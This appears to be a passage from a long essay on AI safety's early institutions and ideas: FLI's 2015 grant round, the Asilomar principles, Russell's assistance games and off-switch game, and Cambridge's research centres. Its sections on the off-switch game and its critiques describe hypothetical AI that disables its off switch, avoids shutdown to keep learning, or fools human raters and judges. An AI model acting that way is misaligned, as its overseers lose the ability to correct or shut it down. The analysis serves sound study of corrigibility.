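This arrangement was the paper's most persuasive feature. Bostrom's paperclip maker and the vacuum cleaner both fail by pursuing a badly stated goal too well, and an engineer who would not read a book about human extinction could still take an interest in the vacuum cleaner. But the resemblance does not show that work on present machines will carry over to future ones, which, unlike the vacuum cleaner, might try to stop people from correcting them. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also reported that experts disagreed about the long-term problems. They quoted a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of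 Artificial Intelligence, which found "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion among its members but still thought more research worthwhile.

### The grants of 2015

The Puerto Rico meeting culminated in the announcement of Musk's $10 million gift, the "ultimate moonshot triumph" that Tegmark had hoped for. CSER (2015) made the news public on 15 January and said most of the money would go to technical research. FLI set aside about $6 million for a first round of grants and invited applications from universities and other non-profit institutions.

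The call for proposals, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, excluded research whose aim was to make AI more capable. The institute gave priority to work that would keep AI beneficial "even if it comes to greatly supersede current capabilities", but accepted near-term projects likely to be first steps towards that. It also said it wanted to fund work that would generally be too speculative or too long-term for a government research agency or a company to support. Short proposals were due on 1 March and full ones on 17 May.

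Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. Sixteen reviewers assessed the proposals, including Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic. Amodei argued for sending 11 proposals to the second round. Ten went through, and four of those received grants. By May Open Philanthropy had concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising proposals, and it contributed $1,186,000. The extra money also let FLI fund projects shorter than three years and still spend all of Musk's $6 million for this round, which had to be paid out in three equal yearly parts. About eight of the 37 winners had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy contributed.

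FLI announced the winners on 1 July and put the total at about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The awards on its published list add up to $6.70 million. FLI did not group them by subject, but their titles and summaries suggest the division below. Some projects could go in more than one row.

| Subject | Awards | Sum | Share | Example |
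|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, verification, security and explanation | 10 | $1,660,144 | 25% | Thomas Dietterich, on systems that notice when a situation is unlike any they know ($200,000) |
| AI policy centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% | Nick Bostrom's joint centre for FHI and CSER |
| Teaching machines human values or ethics | 7 | $1,314,939 | 20% | Stuart Russell, on value alignment ($342,727) |
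| Stability and control of self-modifying or very advanced AI | 4 | $581,800 | 9% | Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, on aligning superintelligence ($250,000) |
| Economics and systems of many AIs | 4 | $526,318 | 8% | Michael Wellman, on AI threats to the financial system ($200,000) |
| Meetings and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% | Wendell Wallach, on workshops for researchers from different fields ($180,000) |
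| Law, weapons and professional ethics | 3 | $378,892 | 6% | Heather Roff, on human control of autonomous weapons ($136,918) |
| Forecasting and strategy | 4 | $293,930 | 4% | Katja Grace, on AI Impacts ($49,310) |

FLI had expected to spend about half of the money on computer science, and it did. Education received less than half of the 15% expected. Roughly a third of the total went to research directly about machines far more capable than those of 2015, but most of that third went to Bostrom's centre. Among the individual projects, mainstream work on reliability did best. Percy Liang of Stanford, for example, received $255,160 to study why learning systems fail without warning when conditions differ from those in their training. A self-driving car that performs well on ordinary days might behave arbitrarily badly in a natural disaster, and most systems of the time could not detect when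 their assumptions no longer held.

The grants were small by the standards of academic science. The 32 project grants averaged about $149,000 and usually ran for two or three years. Grace's award paid for one part-time researcher for a year. Paul Christiano, then a graduate student, received $50,000 for a proposal he called counterfactual oversight, in which a machine would do what a human overseer would have told it to do had one been present.

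### Open Philanthropy's complaints

Open Philanthropy was "very pleased" with the applications and the panel's decisions, but it published a list of complaints about the process. Some applicants did not know what kinds of research were eligible, and others did not know whether their universities could negotiate FLI's 15% limit on overheads, the share of a grant that a university keeps for its general costs. The schedule was short, and FLI had not taken enough advice from people who had run AI grant competitions. Open Philanthropy also found fewer very strong proposals in the first round than it had expected from FLI's estimate. It attributed this to FLI's awkward position of asking it for money while advising it on how to spend that money.

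The most consequential complaint was about budgets. The call had mentioned project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, but FLI told the finalists that proposals below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Ten of the 32 project grants were below that figure. A full proposal could run to 15 pages, and some applicants wondered whether such a small grant was worth the effort. Several applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds.

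Open Philanthropy thought these withdrawals might partly explain why deep learning was "somewhat under-represented", though it had not been able to ask the applicants why they withdrew. "Somewhat" is an understatement, since only one of the 37 titles mentions deep networks. That project's recipient, Fuxin Li at the Georgia Institute of Technology, received $121,642, under 2% of the money, to study when such a network will be wrong. Several other projects, including Liang's, dealt with learning systems in general and so applied to deep networks too.

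Budgets cannot be the whole explanation. Some grant-holders did not expect advanced AI to resemble the AI of their day. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who received $119,670 to work out which safety research was most worth funding, wrote in his summary that superintelligent systems would probably not have "the same architectures we use today". He was only half right, since today's leading models use a design from 2017 but are still deep networks. A funder in 2015 could reasonably have spread its money widely, as Open Philanthropy wanted, because nobody knew which approach would matter. But even a wide spread should have included more than one project on deep learning, which was already winning.

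Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) adds two further worries. Many of the three-year projects had about $60,000 a year, less than the foundation would expect a single graduate student to cost. The foundation had also become more concerned that some researchers might describe work they would have done anyway as AI safety. FLI's agenda made this possible because "robust" covers much of ordinary computer science.

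### The Asilomar Principles

In January 2017 FLI held a second conference, at Asilomar in California. It began with a two-day workshop where grant-holders reported on their projects. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) that he spent the first night "completely star-struck" by the other guests, who included the makers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

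FLI wanted to find out whether AI researchers shared a vision of how people should develop the technology. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers collected opinions from existing reports, condensed them into a list of principles, and sent the list to the participants before the meeting. They then revised it based on the replies. At Asilomar, small groups discussed each principle and sometimes produced several competing versions. The organisers polled everyone on every version and kept only those that at least 90% of the participants supported, which left 23 principles.

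Most of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are general. The first, that the goal of research should be "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence", summarizes the argument of the 2015 letter. A few are more definite about what AI developers should do. Teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Anyone who invests in AI should also fund research on making its use beneficial. Systems designed for recursive self-improvement, meaning that they do the research that produces more capable systems, must be subject to "strict safety and control measures". None of these three principles specifies how much funding to provide, how strict the measures should be, or who would check compliance.

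### Whether agreement committed anybody

The obvious criticism of FLI's 2015 letter is that so many people signed it because it asked for so little. Open Philanthropy's staff had this doubt. Their *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), written when the foundation was still part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called the agenda "very broad, and open to multiple possible interpretations". The staff were unsure whether the signatories had meant to endorse research on losing control of advanced AI. They reasoned that if the signatories had meant this, the problem deserved more attention, and if not, the people best placed to examine the problem were neglecting it, which was also a reason for concern. Since either answer led to the same conclusion, the signatures were weak evidence about the danger itself.

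The comments that FLI collected on the Asilomar Principles show the ambiguity. Two signatories responded differently to the principle that, since there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took it to mean that safety researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the wording but said "this principle bothers me", because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close. He thought fear of superhuman AI distracted from job losses and from terrorists who might use AI.

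The organisers replied that agreement came first because it made the subject respectable. Before 2015, a computer scientist who worked on the safety of advanced AI risked looking like a crank. Kumar reports that the breadth of the letter's support persuaded Musk to pay for the grants. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", Musk said at the time. Open Philanthropy believed that the grant round had made safety research look more legitimate, though it could not say by how much. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) called Puerto Rico a "landmark event" and argued that the activism of 2015 had helped to set the terms of the later debate. Belfield was not a neutral judge, because he worked at CSER, which had helped to organise the conference.

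Weld's own case supports the reply. He had also signed the 2015 letter, and FLI gave him $200,000 to build ethical constraints into planning programs. He might well not have signed a letter about superintelligence. The 2015 letter referred to risks only as "pitfalls", while the 2017 principles mention superintelligence and "catastrophic or existential risks", and nine in ten participants accepted the principles. FLI had chosen the participants, and some held its grants, but two years earlier its organisers had left such words out of the letter.

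The reply works well for the letter, which asked for research that researchers can do themselves once they have money and their colleagues' approval. It works less well for the principles, since competing companies will not cooperate on safety merely because their scientists think they should. Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* quotes Patrick Lin, who attended the conference, telling Gizmodo that it had been an attempt to set standards "in a field that has no cohesive identity".

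A letter could also attract many signatures without vague wording. In July 2015 FLI helped Russell and the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh publish a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. By the end of the year it had over 22,000 signatures, more than twice as many as the letter on beneficial AI, and over 3,000 of them came from AI and robotics researchers. The principle on the same subject that passed the 90% test at Asilomar is only that an arms race in such weapons "should be avoided", with no mention of a ban.

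## The Berkeley case for machines that are unsure what people want

Russell and his two co-authors acknowledged in the 2015 research agenda that "beneficial" had no formal definition that could be used to check a machine. He set out to supply one at CHAI. He defines a beneficial machine as one that has no objectives of its own and pursues people's objectives, without knowing at the start exactly what they are. Most of CHAI's mathematics concerns this uncertainty, because Russell and his colleagues argue that it gives the machine a reason to accept correction.

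### What is wrong with a fixed objective

Since the 1950s most AI researchers have followed what Russell calls the "standard model", in which people give a machine an objective and the machine looks for the actions most likely to achieve it. A route planner, for example, minimises travel time, and a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, maximises a numerical reward that its designers chose. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the standard model a mistake despite its achievements.

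Russell traces the mistake to a definition of intelligence borrowed from people. A person acts intelligently by doing what is likely to achieve his or her own objectives, which is reasonable because people are entitled to have them. Researchers applied the same definition to machines, which have no such entitlement. The result is safe only if the designers state the objective completely and correctly. They can do that for chess, but elsewhere they will nearly always leave something out. A vacuum cleaner might, for example, dump its dirt in order to clean it up again. The same omission does more damage in a more capable machine. Russell compares designers to people granted three wishes by a genie, who always use the third to undo the first two.

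Russell's clearest present-day example, in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is the software that chooses what people see on social media. If its objective is clicks, it can get more of them by changing its users than by suiting them, since people with predictable tastes click more reliably. That incentive follows from the objective, but for his further claim that the algorithms really do learn to manipulate people in this way, Russell cites only a magazine article he co-wrote.

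In the 1980s AI researchers accepted that a machine can be unsure about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but they went on assuming that it knew its objective. Russell finds this odd, because a program that recommends medical treatments, for example, cannot know beforehand how a particular patient weighs pain against a longer life. The assumption is harmless only if the machine can never learn more about its objective, in which case it does equally well by maximising the average of all the possible objectives. But people constantly provide evidence about what they want, which a machine could use.

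Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes three principles to replace the standard model:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

"Preferences" here means how a person would rank entire futures, including risky ones, so it covers everything the person cares about. "Behaviour" is also broad, and includes commands, requests and permissions, things people choose not to do, and the objects and institutions they have built.

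### From watching people to helping them

The third principle has a longer history than the other two. Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and it was the first research topic Open Philanthropy listed for CHAI in 2016. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds the behaviour that maximises a given reward, while the inverse method observes behaviour and works out which reward it seems to maximise. A robot that watches someone go to the coffee machine every morning can infer that the person values coffee.

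*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two flaws in having a robot learn a person's reward in this way and then maximise it. The first is that the robot might learn to want coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by having it aim to get coffee for the person. The more fundamental flaw is that the inverse method assumes the person acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee as quickly as possible is a poor teacher. It would be better for the person to explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, and for the robot to ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

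They therefore described the situation as a game for two players, now called an assistance game. The human and the robot act in the same environment, and each sees what the other does. The human knows their own preferences, represented by θ, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value of θ, which it revises as it watches. After every step, both players receive the same reward, R(s, a, b; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the human's action a, the robot's action b and θ. Because they share this reward, both benefit when the human teaches and the robot learns, although no rule of the game tells them to do so.

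A small example shows how this changes behaviour. A woman and her robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples. The robot then infers that she strongly prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, whereas if she ignored the robot she would do so only at exactly 0.5.

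Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to learn which parts of a grid were valuable by watching a program that played the human. The robot learned more when the program chose its route in order to teach than when the program went straight to the best square and stayed there. This held on every measure, across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences.

Assistance games are hard to solve because each player's best move depends on how the other will interpret it. The same authors proved that the game reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker and some hidden information, which is far easier than the general case but still difficult. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the difficulty by a further exponential factor and dropped the requirement that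 the human be perfectly rational.

### The off-switch game

The programme's best-known result concerns shutdown. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch because, as Russell puts it, it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. The shutdown button studied by Soares and his colleagues could at best make a machine indifferent to being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that is unsure what people want.

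In their game, a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or press the off switch. The person knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot doesn't.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to her and 0.4 to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If she never makes a mistake, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does best by leaving the switch alone, even without an instinct for obedience, because her decision gives it information that it lacked and would use.

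By the general theorem, deferring to a person who never errs is never worse than the robot's best alternative, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The advantage is the smaller of two quantities: the probability that the action is good times its average benefit when good, and the probability that it is bad times its average harm when bad. In the example these are 6 and 4. Deferring is worth 6 and acting without deferring is worth 2, so the robot gains 4 by deferring.

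People do make mistakes, however. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of deferring for any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, and deferring is worth

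0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Deferring is worth more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. If the person decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 1, and the robot would do better to ignore her. Her decision, like a lightning strike that happened to switch the robot off, would carry no information about whether the action is good.

The robot's confidence matters as much as the person's reliability. In the table, the action is still worth either +10 or −10, and only the robot's confidence changes.

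| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Human error rate at which the advantage of deferring disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is certain an action is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring, and it loses an average of 10e if the person has a probability e of making a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought a robot was sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school alone should not give the child an off switch.

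"The Off-Switch Game" uses a more forgiving model of human error than a constant error rate e. Its "noisily rational" person makes mistakes mainly when little depends on the decision. She allows an action of value U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 10, she gets a decision worth 10 wrong about 27% of the time and a decision worth 50 wrong less than 1% of the time. For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is σ² × S − |μ| × C, where S measures how steeply her probability of approval rises as the action gets better and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot is therefore easier to correct when it is more uncertain, and harder to correct when it is more confident that the action is good or bad.

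A robot with no idea what its owner wants cannot choose anything worth proposing, so designers can't make it as unsure as possible. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The theorem depends on many assumptions. It assumes that the person knows what the action is worth to her and decides accordingly, and that asking her has no downside. The robot must aim only to benefit her, reason correctly, and assign realistic probabilities to the possibilities. It can learn about her preferences only from her decision. The theorem also assumes that there is only one person, one robot and one decision. Most objections to the programme concern cases where one of these assumptions fails.

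### A wrong model of the person

An off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake they did not foresee. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), based on research that MIRI supported, showed that the robot may have no reason to defer in exactly this case.

In his example, a risky action is worth 2 to the person if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and each is equally likely. A safe action is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign in place of a minus, so that the robot calculates +54 instead of −50. The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing the person tells it about θ would change its choice, even if it understands her perfectly. There is a 5% chance that the error leads the robot to take the risky action when θ is 1. This lowers the average value of the game by 2.5, while the other cases can add at most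 1.45. Giving the person an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey that either.

Carey's remedy is to hard-code the switch so that the robot shuts down when told to, whatever it calculates. The person can then order the safe action and press the switch if the robot disobeys, which gives an average value of 0.9. This relies on one small piece of verified software instead of a complete and correct model of human preferences. But Carey also showed that if the robot can find a route to its goal that avoids the switch, the faulty robot takes it. When he tried to fix this by rewarding the robot for shutting down, a large reward made even the sound robot switch itself off. A carefully balanced reward failed if avoiding the switch brought the robot even a tiny benefit.

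Russell's side could reply that the robot should also be uncertain about whether its model is right. Carey's answer was that the robot would then have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and no computer can carry out that calculation exactly. Designers would have to use approximations, which might contain the mistake. I see no full reply to this in the original theorem, and the paper that presented it left the problem of wrong models to future work.

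Even a machine with a sound model of a person can misunderstand them. Russell illustrates the off-switch game with an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, all equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and asking first is worth 18. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers a more confident Rob, whose range is −10 to 90. Booking is now worth 40 and asking 40.5. Neth then supposes that Rob sometimes mishears Alice. With these numbers, Rob does better to book without asking if it confuses "yes" and "no" more than about 1.2% of the time.

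Neth also argues that a machine may not value information at all. The off-switch theorem resembles a result published in 1967 by I. J. Good, the statistician who described the "intelligence explosion", that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Good's proof requires a decision-maker who maximises expected value and is certain to revise its probabilities correctly. Designers might prefer a more cautious machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such a machine sometimes avoids evidence because the evidence could mislead it. Correct revision is also too slow to compute in general, so a realistic machine would have to allow for its own errors. This shows that the guarantee is not absolute, but not that a slightly imperfect machine would usually refuse to listen, since Neth needs only some situation in which refusing is rational.

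### A machine that has learned enough

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out a more basic complaint from MIRI's researchers. A machine defers because the person knows something it does not. But if it can learn what she knows by observing her, it has a better plan than deferring or acting at once. It can avoid shutdown, study people until there is nothing more to learn, and then act without them.

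The off-switch game leaves out the plan in which the robot disables the switch, studies the person and then judges the action itself. If the robot would misjudge the action with probability d after this study, the plan is worth 6 − 10d by the same arithmetic as before. If the person errs 10% of the time and the robot would err 5% of the time, deferring is worth 5 and the plan is worth 5.5. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch while it is still quite uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their conclusion.

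One could try to keep the robot learning about human preferences indefinitely by making it believe that human behaviour reveals little about them. According to Arbital, this defeats the purpose, because the robot would then also learn little from a hand reaching for the off switch and would have no reason to heed it.

Arbital accepts the objection that a machine which has really learned what people want no longer needs an off switch, because it will do what they would have asked for, with fewer mistakes. If designers could specify starting assumptions from which a machine would reliably learn the right values, they could let it learn and improve itself as fast as it could. But nobody knew how to write such assumptions down, and a machine that starts from the wrong ones will end up confident and mistaken. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines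 an AI that sincerely tries to satisfy human preferences by filling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure of the colour and would welcome advice about it, but it is certain that people want the paperclips.

Carey's misplaced sign and the coloured paperclips are the same kind of failure. Uncertainty protects people only against mistakes that the machine considers possible. The Berkeley researchers can fairly say that this protects people more than a fixed objective does, and it may be enough for a household robot that knows less than its owner. But a superintelligence would soon know more about people than they could tell it, so the safety of the design would depend almost entirely on its starting assumptions.

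### Whose preferences, and which ones

All the examples so far involve one person. If an action is worth +10 to Alice and −10 to Bob, the off-switch theorem doesn't determine whether a machine should take it, because the theorem covers only cases where the gains and losses fall on the same person. Russell lists this among the open problems, along with several that economists and philosophers have argued over for generations. How should a machine compare one person's benefit with another's? Should it count the preferences of people who enjoy the suffering of others? What should it do about people who want to be richer than their neighbours, when the neighbours want the same? Researchers at CHAI have extended the assistance game to several people, but the mathematics cannot settle these questions.

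Even one person's preferences are hard to infer. A machine that assumed perfect rationality would wrongly conclude that a chess player who made a losing move wanted to lose. It has to model how people actually think in order to tell preferences from mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) builds this into the game by making the robot uncertain both about the person's tastes and about how far her choices stray from them. Preferences also change, so it is unclear whether a machine in 2022 should serve the person of 2022 or the person of 2035. Worse, it might be easier for the machine to change the preferences than to satisfy them, which was Russell's complaint about social media.

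*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more radical objection, based on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there is no θ to discover. The assistance game allows a machine to be unsure which scale of values a person has, but not whether she has one. The paper also objects to treating facts about how people behave as instructions for how a machine ought to behave. It grants that Russell's machines would defer to correction instead of pursuing a fixed target. This concession matters in practice because a person can press an off switch without having a consistent ranking of all possible futures, although the proof that the machine will let her press it assumes that she has such a ranking.

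Criticism also came from inside CHAI, where Thomas Krendl Gilbert worked. He was one of five researchers who compared AI safety with two neighbouring fields in *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean et al., 2021). They wrote that safety researchers had borrowed their methods from economic theory, including its perfectly rational agents, and viewed society mainly as something that might go extinct. They wanted the field to spend less time on paperclip machines and more on comparing the ways AI systems enter people's lives. The complaint about rational agents is only partly fair to CHAI, which had allowed for human error since the off-switch paper. The complaint about society is harder to answer, because a game with one human and one robot includes no institutions.

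### Language models and houses in Minecraft

The companies did not adopt the design. Today's leading AI systems are language models, which first learn to predict text and are then trained further to be helpful. Neth observes that nothing in the transformer, the type of neural network they use, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected value. The off-switch theorem may therefore not describe them even approximately. In 2022 Russell thought it likely that within a decade researchers would move away from relying on deep learning alone and back towards systems built on logic and probability, though so far they have not. In such systems, a designer could say where the uncertainty about preferences was.

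CHAI's main recent attempt to close the gap is a system that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. That method learns from human behaviour, as Russell's third principle requires, but it rewards high ratings rather than help, so an answer that fools the rater scores as well as a useful one. It also judges answers one at a time, which discourages a model from asking what the user meant. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the person's goal is achieved, so asking a clarifying question can lead to more reward later.

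Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The Minecraft version has more than 10^400, because the goal is a house made of ten types of block on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. The human player can see the plan of the house, but the assistant cannot. An assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm placed mostly wrong blocks early in training, so it learned to do almost nothing. In AssistanceZero, one part of the network predicts the house and the human's next moves, and a search procedure adapted from DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero uses those predictions to plan ahead.

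To train the assistant, the researchers needed a simulated human. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and combined imitation of those people with planning. The resulting simulated player worked at about a human pace. With this player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and saved the player roughly 65 of the 245 actions it needed alone. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert, as language models learn from written examples, built about 3%. Real people rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and an expert human helper 4.0. These participants were most impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to correction. If it had built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it often removed the others.

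The experiment is good evidence that assistance games can work outside toy examples, and that being unsure of the goal can make a machine more useful. It is weaker evidence about safety. The researchers did not compare their assistant with one trained on human ratings, because that method did not fit the game, and they did not test whether the assistant would resist shutdown or deceive anyone. They also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

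Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train a language model in the same way. The messages of a conversation would be the moves, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the task was done. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the user cannot see, so the assistant would be rewarded for finding bugs that the user had missed. This plan would remove the reward for fooling the user, but an assistant that could fool the judge would still be rewarded for doing so.

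*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) continues the theoretical work. It studies games in which the human and the robot take turns, and in which the robot's interpretation of an action depends on everything else the human could have done. As in the first assistance games, both players start with the same known probabilities for every possible goal. In the plan for language models, those probabilities would have to come from a collection of tasks the developers had chosen.

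## The Cambridge case for studying opportunities and risks together

Russell and his colleagues narrowed the meaning of "beneficial" until they could write it as an equation, while researchers at Cambridge broadened it. The university's two centres, CSER and CFI, had overlapping founders, but CSER studies catastrophes from any cause, while CFI studies AI, including many uses that could never cause one.

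### Two centres with different missions

The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report*, which follows one from September 2019, lists four areas of research: biological catastrophes, extreme risks to the global environment, risks from AI, and the management of extreme technological risks in general. By 2023 the centre's researchers were also studying supervolcanoes. Its director at the time, the historian Matthew Connelly, thought the world was closer to nuclear war than at any point since the Cold War. AI is an important part of this programme, but so are several dangers that would exist without computers.

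When Ó hÉigeartaigh announced CFI in December 2015, he wrote that its main concern would be making AI safe and beneficial in the long term, but that it would have "a broader remit than CSER's focus on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence". That phrase describes only CSER's work on AI, since the same announcement lists climate change, disease and warfare among CSER's subjects. He gave lethal autonomous weapons as his example of a near-term problem for CFI. CFI would also study different kinds of intelligence and the opportunities that machines more intelligent than people might bring.

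CFI opened in October 2016. In a newsletter article for the European Philosophy of Science Association, Price wrote that its practical goal was to make the best of AI's opportunities over the coming decades. At the time, it had ten projects, most spread over more than one institution. Some addressed technical questions, such as how to align AI with human values or make machine learning fair and understandable, and others belonged to the humanities and social sciences.

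Two programmes at Leverhulme CFI have some bearing on the warnings of 2014, though their subjects look remote from them. One compares the intelligence of machines, people and other animals. Bostrom's argument concerns a machine that surpasses people in nearly every field, so it helps to know whether abilities tend to occur together or separately. The other studies the stories people tell about intelligent machines, from the golden servants of the Greek god Hephaestus to the robots of Karel Čapek's play. Leverhulme CFI and the Royal Society examined how such stories affect the research, reception and regulation of real machines. The warnings themselves are good material for this work, because a Hollywood film prompted the first and the most quoted one was about a demon.

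### The case for a broad mission

Some problems with today's AI will still arise when it is far more capable. Suppose a program rates prisoners for parole and nobody can explain its scores. The prisoner cannot contest the decision, and the official, the programmer and the company can each blame somebody else. If a more capable but equally opaque system ran a power grid, nobody could tell why it acted or who was responsible, and a mistake could kill many people. Research on opacity and accountability is therefore useful for both current and future systems. It can also begin with real failures, whereas nobody can observe a superintelligence.

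In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave, the philosopher who ran CFI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that it was a mistake to treat the "near-term" and "long-term" harms of AI as disconnected subjects. The near-term harms, such as loss of privacy and biased algorithms, came from AI already in use, while the long-term ones were expected from much more capable AI. Seemingly separate communities of researchers worked on each. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought researchers worried about the long term should care about the present because current choices about policies, collaborations and research directions could change what happens later. Those working on present harms could in turn use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans.

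Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, had already called the groups "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed reconciling them through their common interest in AI. A later paper, *Bridging the gap*, suggested borrowing the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. For instance, people who fear discrimination and people who fear extinction could both vote for a rule that companies must test AI systems before release.

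A broad centre also has more potential partners. According to the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight*, the United Nations asked members of CFI to lead the track on trust in AI, one of four at its AI for Good summit, which brought together more than 30 UN agencies. CFI's researchers also contributed to a report by a British parliamentary committee and to AI strategies published by the American government and the European Union. A centre that studied only human extinction would probably have received fewer of these invitations. However, this account of CFI's influence comes from its own university, and such contributions are hard to trace in the final policies.

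The argument from shared problems is weakest for the danger that worried Bostrom most, a machine that behaves well only while it is weak. Rules about who is accountable for a parole score would not reduce that danger. Research on transparency might help if it eventually let people inspect a machine's goals directly, but that is much harder than making a score understandable to a judge.

### Four questions behind two labels

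Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, agreed with Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh that the division did harm, but doubted that the two sides were defined clearly enough to need bridging. Carina Prunkl worked at FHI and Jess Whittlestone at CFI, so this was a disagreement among close colleagues. Prunkl and Whittlestone found that authors used "near-term" and "long-term" to answer four different questions, sometimes switching between them within a single definition.

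| Dimension | Question | Usual "near-term" answer | Usual "long-term" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How advanced is the AI? | Like today's systems | Far more advanced |
| Impacts | When do the effects occur? | Now or very soon | Far in the future |
| Certainty | How well do researchers understand the problem? | Fairly well | Poorly, so the work is speculative |
| Extremity | How large must the harm be to deserve attention? | Any size | Very large |

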